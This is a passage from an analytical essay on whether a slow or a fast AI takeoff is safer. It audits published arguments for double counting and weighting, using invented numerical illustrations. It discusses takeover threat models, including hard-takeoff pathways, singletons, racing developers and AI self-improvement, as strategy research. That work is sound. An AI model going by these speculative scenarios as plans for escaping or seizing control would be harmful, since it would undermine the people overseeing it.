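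The overlap is partial. Serial research takes months whether or not anything goes wrong, and legislators can use extra time to finish a law begun before any accident. Statisticians have a similar problem when a cause works through two intermediate steps and the first also affects the second. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) separates four paths in such cases. Here are those paths for a slower takeoff, with warning signs and safety research as the two steps. The numbers are invented.

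| Path | Example | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Through warning signs only | A company withdraws a model after an accident | 3 points |
| Through warning signs, then research | Researchers study the accident and fix its cause | 9 points |
| Through research only | Researchers finish a long series of experiments | 6 points |
| Through neither | People have longer to adapt to AI | 2 points |

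The slower takeoff lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in total. An author who credits "warning signs" with every effect that passes through them gives that item 12 points, and the same method gives "research time" 15. The sum is 27 points, more than the total benefit, because the 9 points in the second row are counted under both items. Together, the two items account for 18 points. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) gives the rule that a total effect equals the effect along any chosen set of paths plus the effect along all the others. To avoid double counting, each path therefore has to go under only one item.

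Statisticians estimate such effects from data on many individuals, but a takeoff will happen at most once, so nobody can fill in this table from evidence. Writing down the paths still shows where two items overlap, even if the size of the overlap is a guess.

To find overlaps, the manual also suggests comparing two drugs that are identical on every criterion except that one meets a greater medical need, and asking whether a company would prefer that one. Here, the comparison is between two takeoffs with equally good safety research and government responses, where one produced more warning signs. Someone with no preference between them valued the signs only for their effect on research and government responses, and should merge the items. Anyone who prefers the takeoff with more signs has to name another benefit, such as a company withdrawing a model at once.

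### What repetition does to the total

Suppose a catastrophe has even odds (a 50% chance) in a fast takeoff, and an author believes that warning signs, research time and institutional response would each multiply those odds by 0.7 in a slow takeoff. The odds in a slow takeoff then depend on how many separate effects the three items describe.

| Separate effects | Odds of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe |
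|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.343 to 1 | 26% |
| Two | 0.49 to 1 | 33% |
| One | 0.7 to 1 | 41% |

The author rates each item the same in every row, but a slow takeoff lowers the risk by 24 points in the first row and by only 9 in the last. Multiplying all three figures is correct only if each 0.7 is the author's estimate of what that item adds beyond the others.

Merging items also changes how easily the case can fail. A long list of reasons can look stronger than it is when the items are really steps in one argument, because the argument fails if any step does. If an author is 80% sure of each of three unrelated benefits, there is a 99% chance that at least one is real. If the three are steps that must all happen for people to gain anything, the chance of any gain is only 51%.

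Items can also be worth more together than apart. The manual compares this with a trifle, which people may enjoy for the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge as well as the amounts. To spot such items, *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), a British civil service guide, suggests listening for the words "it depends". The value of a warning sign, for example, depends on whether anybody has the time and authority to act on it, so nobody can sensibly score it on its own.

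When causes interact, the share of an effect credited to each may depend on which is removed first, even in a complete model. In Gan's model, competition for the prize and each company's limited share of the danger both raise the risk from racing. In the main case, removing competition first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but the average over both orders of removal is 65%. In a version with a lower starting risk, the figures are 69% and 44%, so removing competition second closes only about 19% of the gap. An author who credits 69% to competition and then measures the other cause's share separately could easily account for more than the whole gap.

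### Repetitions in the lists

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count time for safety work twice. Their two main reasons for preferring a slow takeoff both depend on it. They cite it again under their third reason, the survival of several competing systems, because a stable balance of power "gives more time for work to ensure a safe future". If they mean the same research during the same months, the second mention adds nothing to the first two reasons.

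They may instead mean that if no one group can dictate what happens after takeoff, people have longer to settle how to live with advanced AI before anybody makes an irreversible decision. That would be an additional benefit, since it would come at a different time and through politics as well as research. In either case, the repetition barely weakens their conclusion, because they thought the overall value of having many competitors was unclear and based their recommendation on the amount of safety work.

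Their first two reasons both depend on people seeing the threat more clearly, but they are separate effects and don't repeat each other. The first is that projects are better aimed, which makes each one more valuable. The second is that more people are concerned, which produces more projects.

The writer who wanted to slow AI progress in 2023 gave two reasons for speeding it up that have the same benefit. Delaying a race with China and smoothing out takeoff would both give people more time to experiment with powerful systems, which the writer valued far more than time for theory alone. The writer acknowledges the overlap, but it is still easy to count the same months twice. If takeoff would end in four years and Chinese companies would catch up in six, holding those companies back for longer would add no time for experiments. A race with China could be dangerous in other ways, such as by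 making war more likely, and those dangers would deserve a separate entry.

The 2023 reconstruction of Altman's case relies on coordination at three points. Companies can coordinate more easily while there are few of them, which helps make takeoff slow. A slow takeoff then gives them time to coordinate once the danger is clearer. Finally, their ability to agree on a slowdown after an alarming test is one of the main reasons to think they could get through takeoff safely.

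This isn't necessarily circular, because a modest early agreement could buy enough time to negotiate a stronger one, as the reconstruction suggests. But if one company breaks the early agreement, takeoff gets shorter and leaves less time to repair the damage, so the three uses of coordination are likely to succeed or fail together.

KR's 2020 list handles the overlap best. KR discusses precursor systems, researchers' attitudes and competent institutions separately, but says that people can use precursor systems only if they have the other two. The three are therefore conditions for one benefit, and counting them as three benefits misreads the list.

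### Why overhang belongs with the causes

Hardware overhang helps determine how fast takeoff is, so it matters to anyone who wants to bring about a particular speed, but it is not a reason why that speed is safe or dangerous. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) correctly treats it as a cause of takeoff speed. The model gives three ways a hard takeoff could happen: the AI uses abundant existing hardware (hardware overhang), rapidly develops faster hardware, or rapidly develops smarter software.

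The civil service guide gives an example of the difference. An organisation that wants more training capacity can list indoor and outdoor capacity under that heading, but not the number of trainers, because hiring trainers is only one way to get that capacity. Reducing the overhang is likewise one way to get a slower takeoff. If it would lengthen takeoff by a year, and that year would lower the risk by 10 points, the total benefit is 10 points. An author who lists 10 points for the smaller overhang and another 10 for the extra year has counted the same benefit twice.

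Altman gives overhang only as a reason to expect a slow takeoff. A reader makes a mistake by counting it as another reason to prefer a slow takeoff.

Overhang can also create a danger that would remain even if takeoff were slow. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that cheap, abundant hardware would let more organisations afford to build superintelligence, perhaps including small teams with low budgets. This makes fast takeoffs look worse than their speed alone would make them, because worlds with a large overhang would tend to have both a fast takeoff and more groups capable of causing a disaster.

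The number of competitors is harder to classify because it can be both a cause and an effect of takeoff speed. A slow takeoff gives competitors time to catch up, but in Gan's model, more competitors make takeoff faster. An author can separate the two by listing the number of competitors at the start of takeoff as a cause and counting only those who join later as an effect.

### Worlds that are slow and worlds that somebody slows

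A list of dangers could describe how much risk there is in worlds where takeoff turns out to be slow, or how the risk would change if somebody made takeoff slower. The two can differ, because whatever made takeoff slow may also have made AI more or less dangerous.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of neuromorphic AI has this structure, because the opacity that might slow its self-improvement would also make it harder to control. This worry about control was common at the time. *Superintelligence 27*, another of the reading-group guides to Bostrom's book, gives it as a reason not to promote brain emulation (copying a brain in software).

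In this illustration, opacity makes a slow takeoff much more likely but adds 30 points to the risk at either speed. A slow takeoff lowers the risk by 20 points for either design.

| Design | Chance of a slow takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Opaque | 90% | 60% | 40% | 42% |

If developers are equally likely to choose either design, the average risk is 37% in worlds with a slow takeoff and 33% in worlds with a fast one. Slow takeoffs look more dangerous because 90% of the slow worlds contain opaque AI, but slowing takeoff without changing the design would always make people safer.

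Developers choosing a design need the last column. Choosing the opaque one makes a slow takeoff 80 points more likely, which is worth 16 points of risk (80% of 20), but the opacity costs 30. In general, if a design raises the chance of a slow takeoff by *q*, a slow takeoff lowers the risk by *b*, and the design itself raises the risk by *c*, it is the safer choice only if

*qb* > *c*

If slowness added 60 points and opacity subtracted 10, the opaque design would be far safer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's tentative preference for neuromorphic AI fits this rule, given how much they valued a slow takeoff. But they did not estimate the harm from opacity, and opacity probably also reduces the benefit of slowness. They wanted a slow takeoff largely because researchers would come to understand the threat, and researchers would learn less from a system they can't understand.

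Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw part of this problem. They advised technical researchers to prepare for a fast takeoff, but warned that anyone choosing a strategy should not assume one, because the strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is. Their opponents considered only how bad neuromorphic AI would be if takeoff was fast. It would be just as wrong to consider only how good a slow takeoff would be and ignore what made it slow.

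The difficulty of making AI safe could produce the same confusion. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that an AI would hesitate to build a smarter version of itself if it couldn't be sure the new version would share its goals. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, defends a similar view, but allows that some AIs might fail to recognise the danger and others might solve the problem and improve themselves safely. If the argument is right, slow takeoffs will be more common in the worlds where AI is hardest to make safe, so their outcomes would look poor even if the slowness itself helped.

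The argument has a serious weakness. In the comments under *If Alignment is Hard*, one reader replied that an AI already has its values and can improve parts of itself that don't depend on them. Another thought AIs might stop to solve the alignment problem, but only once they were vastly more intelligent than people. Caution at that stage would not lengthen the part of takeoff when people can still do something useful.

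### Why hurrying may not produce a slow takeoff

The same distinction explains part of the dispute about whether early takeoffs are slower. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* holds the difficulty of building AGI fixed and concludes that a gradual takeoff would bring AGI sooner, presumably because weaker AI can help build it. One reader objected that if AGI arrived tomorrow through a fast takeoff, no gradual takeoff could be that early. The reply was that this comparison doesn't hold difficulty fixed, because people already know enough to build AGI in the fast scenario but not in the gradual one.

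Cotra suspects that whatever makes takeoff slower probably also delays its start, which is compatible with the post's conclusion. If AGI is harder to build in some worlds than in others, takeoff may both start later and go more slowly in the worlds where it is harder, even though a gradual takeoff would bring AGI sooner at any given level of difficulty.

A company deciding how much to invest needs to know how its own investment would affect the speed of takeoff. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, extra investment makes takeoff significantly faster if spending on AI would not otherwise reach its maximum before takeoff, as might happen with short timelines. If spending would reach its maximum anyway, investing earlier leaves the maximum speed of takeoff unchanged. So in this model, a company that brought takeoff forward by spending more would not make it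 gentler, even if early takeoffs tended to be gentle.

The effect of slowing takeoff also depends on what researchers learn in the extra time, who slows down, and when. In Gan's model, each extra month of safety research lowers the danger still ahead by about 8%, but it also exposes people to existing systems for another month. If researchers learned nothing in that month, it would only add danger. When one company adopts the pace that would suit all three, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. A participant in the 2023 discussion noted that slowing progress just before the greatest danger seems much more valuable than slowing it earlier.

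### A test for any list

These problems suggest a short test:

1. For each item, write down the path from the speed of takeoff to the catastrophe.
2. Merge items that share a path, unless one of them would still matter with the others held equal.
3. Move anything that affects how fast takeoff is into a separate column of causes.

The 2023 reconstruction of Altman's case is a good list to try it on because it covers so much. It has ten relevant items.

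| Items in the case | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Experiments on very powerful systems; using each generation of AI to align the next | Merge as better safety research |
| Time to respond to new capabilities; time to coordinate once the danger is clear; time to regulate | Merge as better control by companies and governments |
| Fewer jumps beyond existing safeguards | Divide between research and control, since a jump is dangerous because it outruns both |
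| Time for people to adapt to AI | Keep as a separate benefit |
| More developers and wider access to powerful models | Keep as a disadvantage of slow takeoff |
| Few companies to coordinate at present; little unused computing power | Move to the causes of a slow takeoff |

The test leaves three benefits of a slow takeoff, one disadvantage, and two reasons to think that starting early would make takeoff slow. Two of the benefits, research and control, still overlap where both depend on the same warning signs.

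The separate columns also show which estimates depend on each premise. Someone who thinks a large overhang is unlikely should revise only the chance that an early start produces a slow takeoff, while someone who doubts that rival companies can coordinate should also expect less benefit from a slow takeoff if it happens.

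## How the items were weighted, and why the verdicts differ

Even after merging overlapping items, an author has to judge how much each remaining item changes the risk before reaching a verdict. Counting the items on each side is not enough, because one disadvantage of a slow takeoff could matter more than three benefits. Most authors weighed the items in a sentence or two.

### How each author set the weights

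Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, based their verdict on one item, the much greater amount of safety work they expected in a slow takeoff. They thought this "could easily outweigh our other information" about which speed is better. They did not estimate how much a slow takeoff might add to any risk, but they accepted that a better understanding of the scenarios could overturn their conclusion.

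This weight is an amount of work, and its effect on the risk depends on how much the work achieves. In the earlier illustration, each doubling of safety work added 4 percentage points to the chance of success, so 600 times as much effective work added about 37 points. If a slow takeoff also added 10 points of risk through competition, it would still be much safer. But if each doubling added only 1 point, the same extra work would add about 9 points, and the fast takeoff would be slightly safer. A reader can therefore accept their claims about the amount of work and still reject their verdict.

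KR's 2020 list gives no weights. KR leaned towards seeing slow takeoff as safer, despite doubts about institutions, partly because engineers who can move in small steps seem more likely to catch something dangerous in time, and partly because the technical problem would probably be easier.

Those doubts are compatible with that verdict. Suppose a slow takeoff could remove 8 percentage points of technical risk but would add 5 through competition. If the whole reduction depends on competent institutions, a slow takeoff is safer only if the chance of having them is above 62.5%. If engineers would achieve half the reduction without them, a slow takeoff is safer if that chance is above 25%.

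Altman gave no weights either. In his 2023 essay for OpenAI, he wrote that society might need a slowdown to adapt even if the technical problem did not require one. He mentioned that releasing models could accelerate an unsafe race, but only as a possible reason for OpenAI to change its release plans. He did not count racing against a slow takeoff, so his comparison of speeds includes no drawback to weigh against the benefits of a slow one.

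*Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agrees with Altman. It gives most weight to time spent experimenting with powerful systems, because people can use that time to demonstrate dangers and try out solutions.

Forethought's 2026 note is unusual in giving numbers, although they concern timelines. Two of its authors, identified as Mia and Will, each estimated how likely an excellent future would be if AI did not take over. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier dangers having been avoided.

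| Probability of | Mia, AI research automated by 2027 | Mia, by 2035 | Will, by 2027 | Will, by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
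| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Mia's totals are four or five times Will's, mainly because they disagree about people's values. They still both rank 2035 ahead of 2027, because the ranking depends on how each person's estimates change between the two dates. (Mia's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. The correction would not change the ranking.)

Before the exercise, the authors thought longer timelines would probably come out best. Afterwards they warned that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have put short timelines first. Verdicts based on a sentence or two of weighing are unlikely to be more stable.

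### The 2023 exchange about racing

The clearest disagreement about weights is in the comments under *Are short timelines actually bad?*. One commenter summarised the main effects. Shorter timelines increase the risk of accidents, because researchers have less time to solve the technical problem, but they reduce misuse and lead to slower takeoffs. Slower takeoffs reduce the risk of accidents, because people can try things and correct mistakes, but also increase the competitive and economic pressure to release an unsafe model.

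The commenter thought most of the danger came from the unsolved technical problem and from this pressure, and tentatively chose long timelines with a fast takeoff as the safest combination. Altman chose the opposite, but the commenter accepted two of his main premises, that a slow takeoff helps people solve the technical problem and that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely.

The two parts of the commenter's choice, long timelines and a fast takeoff, also support each other. Long timelines give researchers more time to solve the technical problem in advance, so they have less left to learn during takeoff. Race pressure then makes up a larger share of the remaining danger, which strengthens the case for a fast takeoff.

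A second participant partly agreed and added two effects. A slower takeoff could produce warning signs, which would give most or all major developers clearer evidence of the risks. That could improve governance and reduce the pressure to rush. Shorter timelines would also give Chinese companies less chance to take the lead, which would reduce that pressure further.

The commenter accepted that both effects were real. They had not thought of the first one immediately because they didn't expect better governance to outweigh the harm from longer competition. They were not confident about this and declined to write down their reasons. On China, they replied that American companies led Chinese ones by several years, much more than they led each other, so a race between companies was the greater worry. On Epoch AI's index, the median lead has lasted only about seven weeks since early 2024, which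 supports the point about companies.

The exchange stopped there. Both participants believed a slow takeoff would bring more competition and better governance, but neither offered a way to estimate which effect was larger.

### The disagreement in numbers

The two participants need to disagree about very little to reach different verdicts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a slow takeoff multiplies the risk of technical failure by 0.6, because people can learn from mistakes, and multiplies the risk from racing by 1.5. All the risks below are in percentage points.

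| Technical risk if fast | Race risk if fast | Race multiplier | Total if fast | Total if slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 30 | 12 + 15 = 27 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 30 | 9 + 22.5 = 31.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 1.2 | 30 | 9 + 18 = 27 |

Moving 5 points from technical failure to racing makes the fast takeoff the safer one, even though both people agree on the total risk and on how a slow takeoff changes each part. If better governance then cuts the race multiplier to 1.2, the slow takeoff becomes the safer one again.

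More generally, let *T* be the technical risk in a fast takeoff and *R* the race risk. A slow takeoff multiplies them by *a* and *b*, where *a* is below 1 and *b* is above 1. It is safer if

*aT* + *bR* < *T* + *R*

which is the same as

*T*/*R* > (*b* − 1) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With multipliers of 0.6 and 1.5, the tipping ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25, so the slow takeoff is safer only if the risk from technical failure is more than 1.25 times the risk from racing. With a race multiplier of 1.2, the ratio falls to 0.5.

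The formula also gives how much governance the second participant needs. If each risk starts at 15 points, the two speeds are equally dangerous when the race multiplier is 1.4, so better governance has to remove only a fifth of the extra race risk. If technical failure starts at 10 points and racing at 20, the multiplier has to fall to 1.2, which means removing three-fifths of the extra race risk. The commenter's doubts are much more reasonable in the second case.

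Adding the two risks is an approximation that works when both are small, because it counts cases where both disasters would happen twice. If the risks are independent, the exact total is *T* + *R* − *TR*, with the risks written as fractions, and a slow takeoff is safer if

(1 − *a*)*T* − (*b* − 1)*R* > (1 − *ab*)*TR*

The right-hand side is tiny for the risks in the table, and the exact totals keep the approximation's order in all three rows. In the first row, the exact totals are 28% for fast and 25.2% for slow. With a technical risk of 50% and a race risk of 40%, the approximation gives a tie, but the exact totals are 70% for fast and 72% for slow.

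Treating racing and technical failure as separate disasters may be a more serious mistake. The commenter was worried about pressure to release an unsafe model, and there would be no such model if researchers had solved the technical problem. Suppose catastrophe requires both an unsolved problem and a developer who goes ahead anyway. If the chances of these in a fast takeoff are 50% and 60%, the risk is 30%. A slow takeoff multiplies the first chance by 0.6 and the second by 1.5, so the risk falls to 27%.

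In this version, the slow takeoff is safer whatever the two starting chances are, provided the multipliers stay the same. The commenter would have to argue that racing gets worse by a factor of more than about 1.67, enough to outweigh everything people learn. Racing can cause other disasters, such as a war, so the truth is probably a mixture of the two versions. But anyone who lists accidents and racing separately should say whether racing would still be dangerous if the technical problem were solved.

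### Disagreements that are not about weights

The participants in the 2023 exchange never said how long a slow takeoff lasts. A person's multipliers could change a lot with its length, since researchers might learn most of what they need in the first few years while competitors keep arriving. Suppose technical risk and race risk are 15 points each in a six-month takeoff, for a total of 30. A three-year takeoff that multiplies technical risk by 0.6 and race risk by 1.2 lowers the total to 27, while a 20-year takeoff that multiplies them by 0.5 and 1.8 raises it to 34.5. The same person could therefore call a slow takeoff safer or more dangerous than a fast one, depending on the length they assume.

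People can also disagree about the overall danger because they expect different speeds. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that many people who are not very worried about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will then take a very long time to transform the real world. Their optimism may come more from expecting this long delay than from how they weight the items.

The second participant in the exchange suspected that it also mattered when AGI would otherwise arrive. If that was in 30 years, China would have plenty of time to catch up, so bringing AGI forward could prevent a race. If it was in 10 years, bringing it forward would have a much smaller effect. Two people can therefore give the race with China different weights because they imagine shortening different timelines.

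The verdict also depends on which catastrophes an author includes. The 2023 commenter noticed that shorter timelines reduce misuse, but did not count misuse among the main dangers. Another participant thought that people who want to delay AI should consider other risks, such as engineered pandemics, that human-level AI might prevent. This participant believed those risks were much smaller than the danger added by short timelines, but would have supported accelerating AI if they had been much larger.

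In a separate LessWrong discussion of Altman's quadrants, a commenter also preferred long timelines and a fast takeoff, mostly because a fast takeoff would probably produce a singleton, a single ruler that could stop anyone from developing a technology that destroys everybody. Competing AIs might instead threaten to use such a technology as blackmail. The commenter also thought that competing AIs made futures of extreme suffering more likely, and that avoiding those futures was an advantage of a singleton even if it killed everyone. Most of the lists treat extinction as the worst or nearly the worst outcome, and an author who does that would give this argument much less weight.

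### Which part of takeoff is slow

A takeoff can start slowly and end fast. In OpenAI's 2023 essay, Sam Altman writes that even if the transition starts slowly, it will probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". He recommends that developers coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Without that coordination, the takeoff he prefers could be slow at first, when the systems are least dangerous, and speed up as they become most dangerous.

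The second participant in the 2023 exchange raised a similar objection to the recent investment in language models, which they thought had slowed only the early part of the curve. The commenter who preferred a fast takeoff agreed that people needed finer distinctions than "slower takeoff".

Slowing down early can make it harder to slow down later. *Slowing AI* recommends preserving the leading developers' head start, because a leader can take the time to be careful near the end only if its rivals are some way behind. A temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would let other developers catch up. For example, if a leader is six months ahead and a ban holds it in place for four months while its rivals keep advancing, it has only two months left for caution later. Making computing power more expensive would slow everyone roughly equally, and limiting the spread of ideas would mostly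 slow the followers.

Extra time near the end also has drawbacks. felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a longer stay at a dangerous level gives thieves more time to steal a model and lets similar abilities spread beyond the leading developers. Staying there could make things worse if people do no useful work in that time. It may also be unclear when the dangerous period has begun.

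OpenAI's position has moved towards a late slowdown. On 6 September 2026, it reported that its AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. In a second post that day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Fortune (2026). This is consistent with Altman's 2023 argument for giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it. OpenAI could do the first by itself, but the second depends on other companies agreeing to slow down.

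### Which speed is safer, which to promote and which to prepare for

People sometimes treat a verdict on takeoff speed as one answer when it could be an answer to any of three questions:

1. Which speed would be safer if it happened?
2. Which speed should people try to bring about?
3. Which speed should people prepare for?

Someone can consistently answer "slow" to the first two questions and "fast" to the third, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did in 2014. Which speed is most likely is another separate question. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, but his group's plan proposes about a decade of slower, more transparent development. He told Lawfare that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction.

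Kokotajlo's plan also shows how a policy can change the weights. Axios reports that it would spread power across more companies and countries, which sounds like what the 2023 commenter feared. But it would also slow research and force laboratories to be more open, so those competitors would be under less pressure to rush. A slow takeoff under such an agreement could have a much lower race multiplier than one caused by technical difficulty.

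People deciding which speed to promote also need to know what their actions would change. A commenter under *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* imagined two worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and AI is hard to make safe, so people have a 1% chance of survival if companies don't accelerate and none if they do. In the other, unused computing power and money matter a great deal, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%.

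If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the overall chance of survival from 3% to 25%. On these figures, people should accelerate unless they are about 98% sure that they live in the first world. The result depends almost entirely on the 45-point gain, for which the commenter offered no calculation. If the gain were only 1 point and both worlds were equally likely, the two policies would be equally good. The example is still useful because it compares actions companies can take, rather than takeoffs they might prefer.

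People also argue for moving fast on quite different grounds, and AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several. Faster work now might make progress smoother, or force later progress to be slower. Or safety work might be best done just before the dangerous systems arrive, in which case developers should get as close as possible and then stop. This last argument requires that developers be able to stop, unlike the argument about smoother progress.

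*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments could have significant leverage to slow AI, because leading AI systems need large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. It also warns that efforts at restraint can do more harm than good. So the claim that a slow takeoff is safer supports a particular policy only if that policy would slow the dangerous part of takeoff with acceptable downsides.

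### Why prepare for the speed that nobody wants

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised aiming technical research at fast takeoffs, where little of it would otherwise get done. They described this advice as a hedge, so it doesn't show that they wanted a fast takeoff.

In 2017 a reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's note asked whether its advice depended on how hard it is to make AI safe. The reader's thought was that if success in a fast takeoff is almost hopeless, extra work there might achieve very little, while in a slow takeoff it might make the difference between failure and success. According to the reply, difficulty should change the calculation only modestly, because nobody had very robust arguments about how hard the problem was. The reader's picture was plausible if success depended on the logarithm of the amount of work, so that each doubling counted equally, but even then early work would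 probably matter more.

Using the logarithm of the amount of work makes a large difference. Suppose a slow takeoff brings 600 times as much work as a fast one. Doubling the work adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success in the slow takeoff, but only 1 in the fast one, because the problem is nearly hopeless there. A single project is still worth 75 times as much in the fast takeoff, because it is a 600 times larger step towards a doubling. If success depended on the plain amount of work and the curve were eight times as steep in the slow takeoff, the project would be worth eight times as much in the slow one. The reply accepted that this was conceivable, but only for someone who understood the problem very well and had good reason to be confident of that.

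KR objected that slow takeoff should not be mostly neglected in favour of work on fast scenarios. Whether that objection succeeds depends on both probability and leverage, meaning how much difference an extra project would make. If a project is worth *k* times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, people should aim it at a fast takeoff when the chance of one is above

1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

| Value in a fast takeoff compared with a slow one | Chance of a fast takeoff needed |
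|---|---|
| 600 times | 0.2% |
| 75 times | 1.3% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |

An early reader of the 2014 note thought takeoffs lasting days or months were too unlikely to prioritize. The reader preferred to focus on takeoffs lasting a few years, and expected that people who shaped society's approach to a slow takeoff early on would have a lasting advantage. If so, *k* could be small for work on institutions, because even many latecomers could not easily replace the early work.

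KR's reasons also apply best to that kind of work. KR expected that in a slow takeoff, adaptable people who had already thought about the problems would be more useful than detailed plans. Few such people would be available if the field had spent the intervening years preparing only for a sudden takeoff.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to focus on fast takeoffs applied only to direct technical research. A field could follow it and still have many of its lawyers, economists and policy researchers work on slow takeoffs. At some point it also makes sense for technical researchers to divide their efforts, because each project on fast takeoffs makes the next one slightly less valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the field was already focused on fast takeoffs in 2014, so KR's complaint six years later could be right even if the earlier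 advice was sound.
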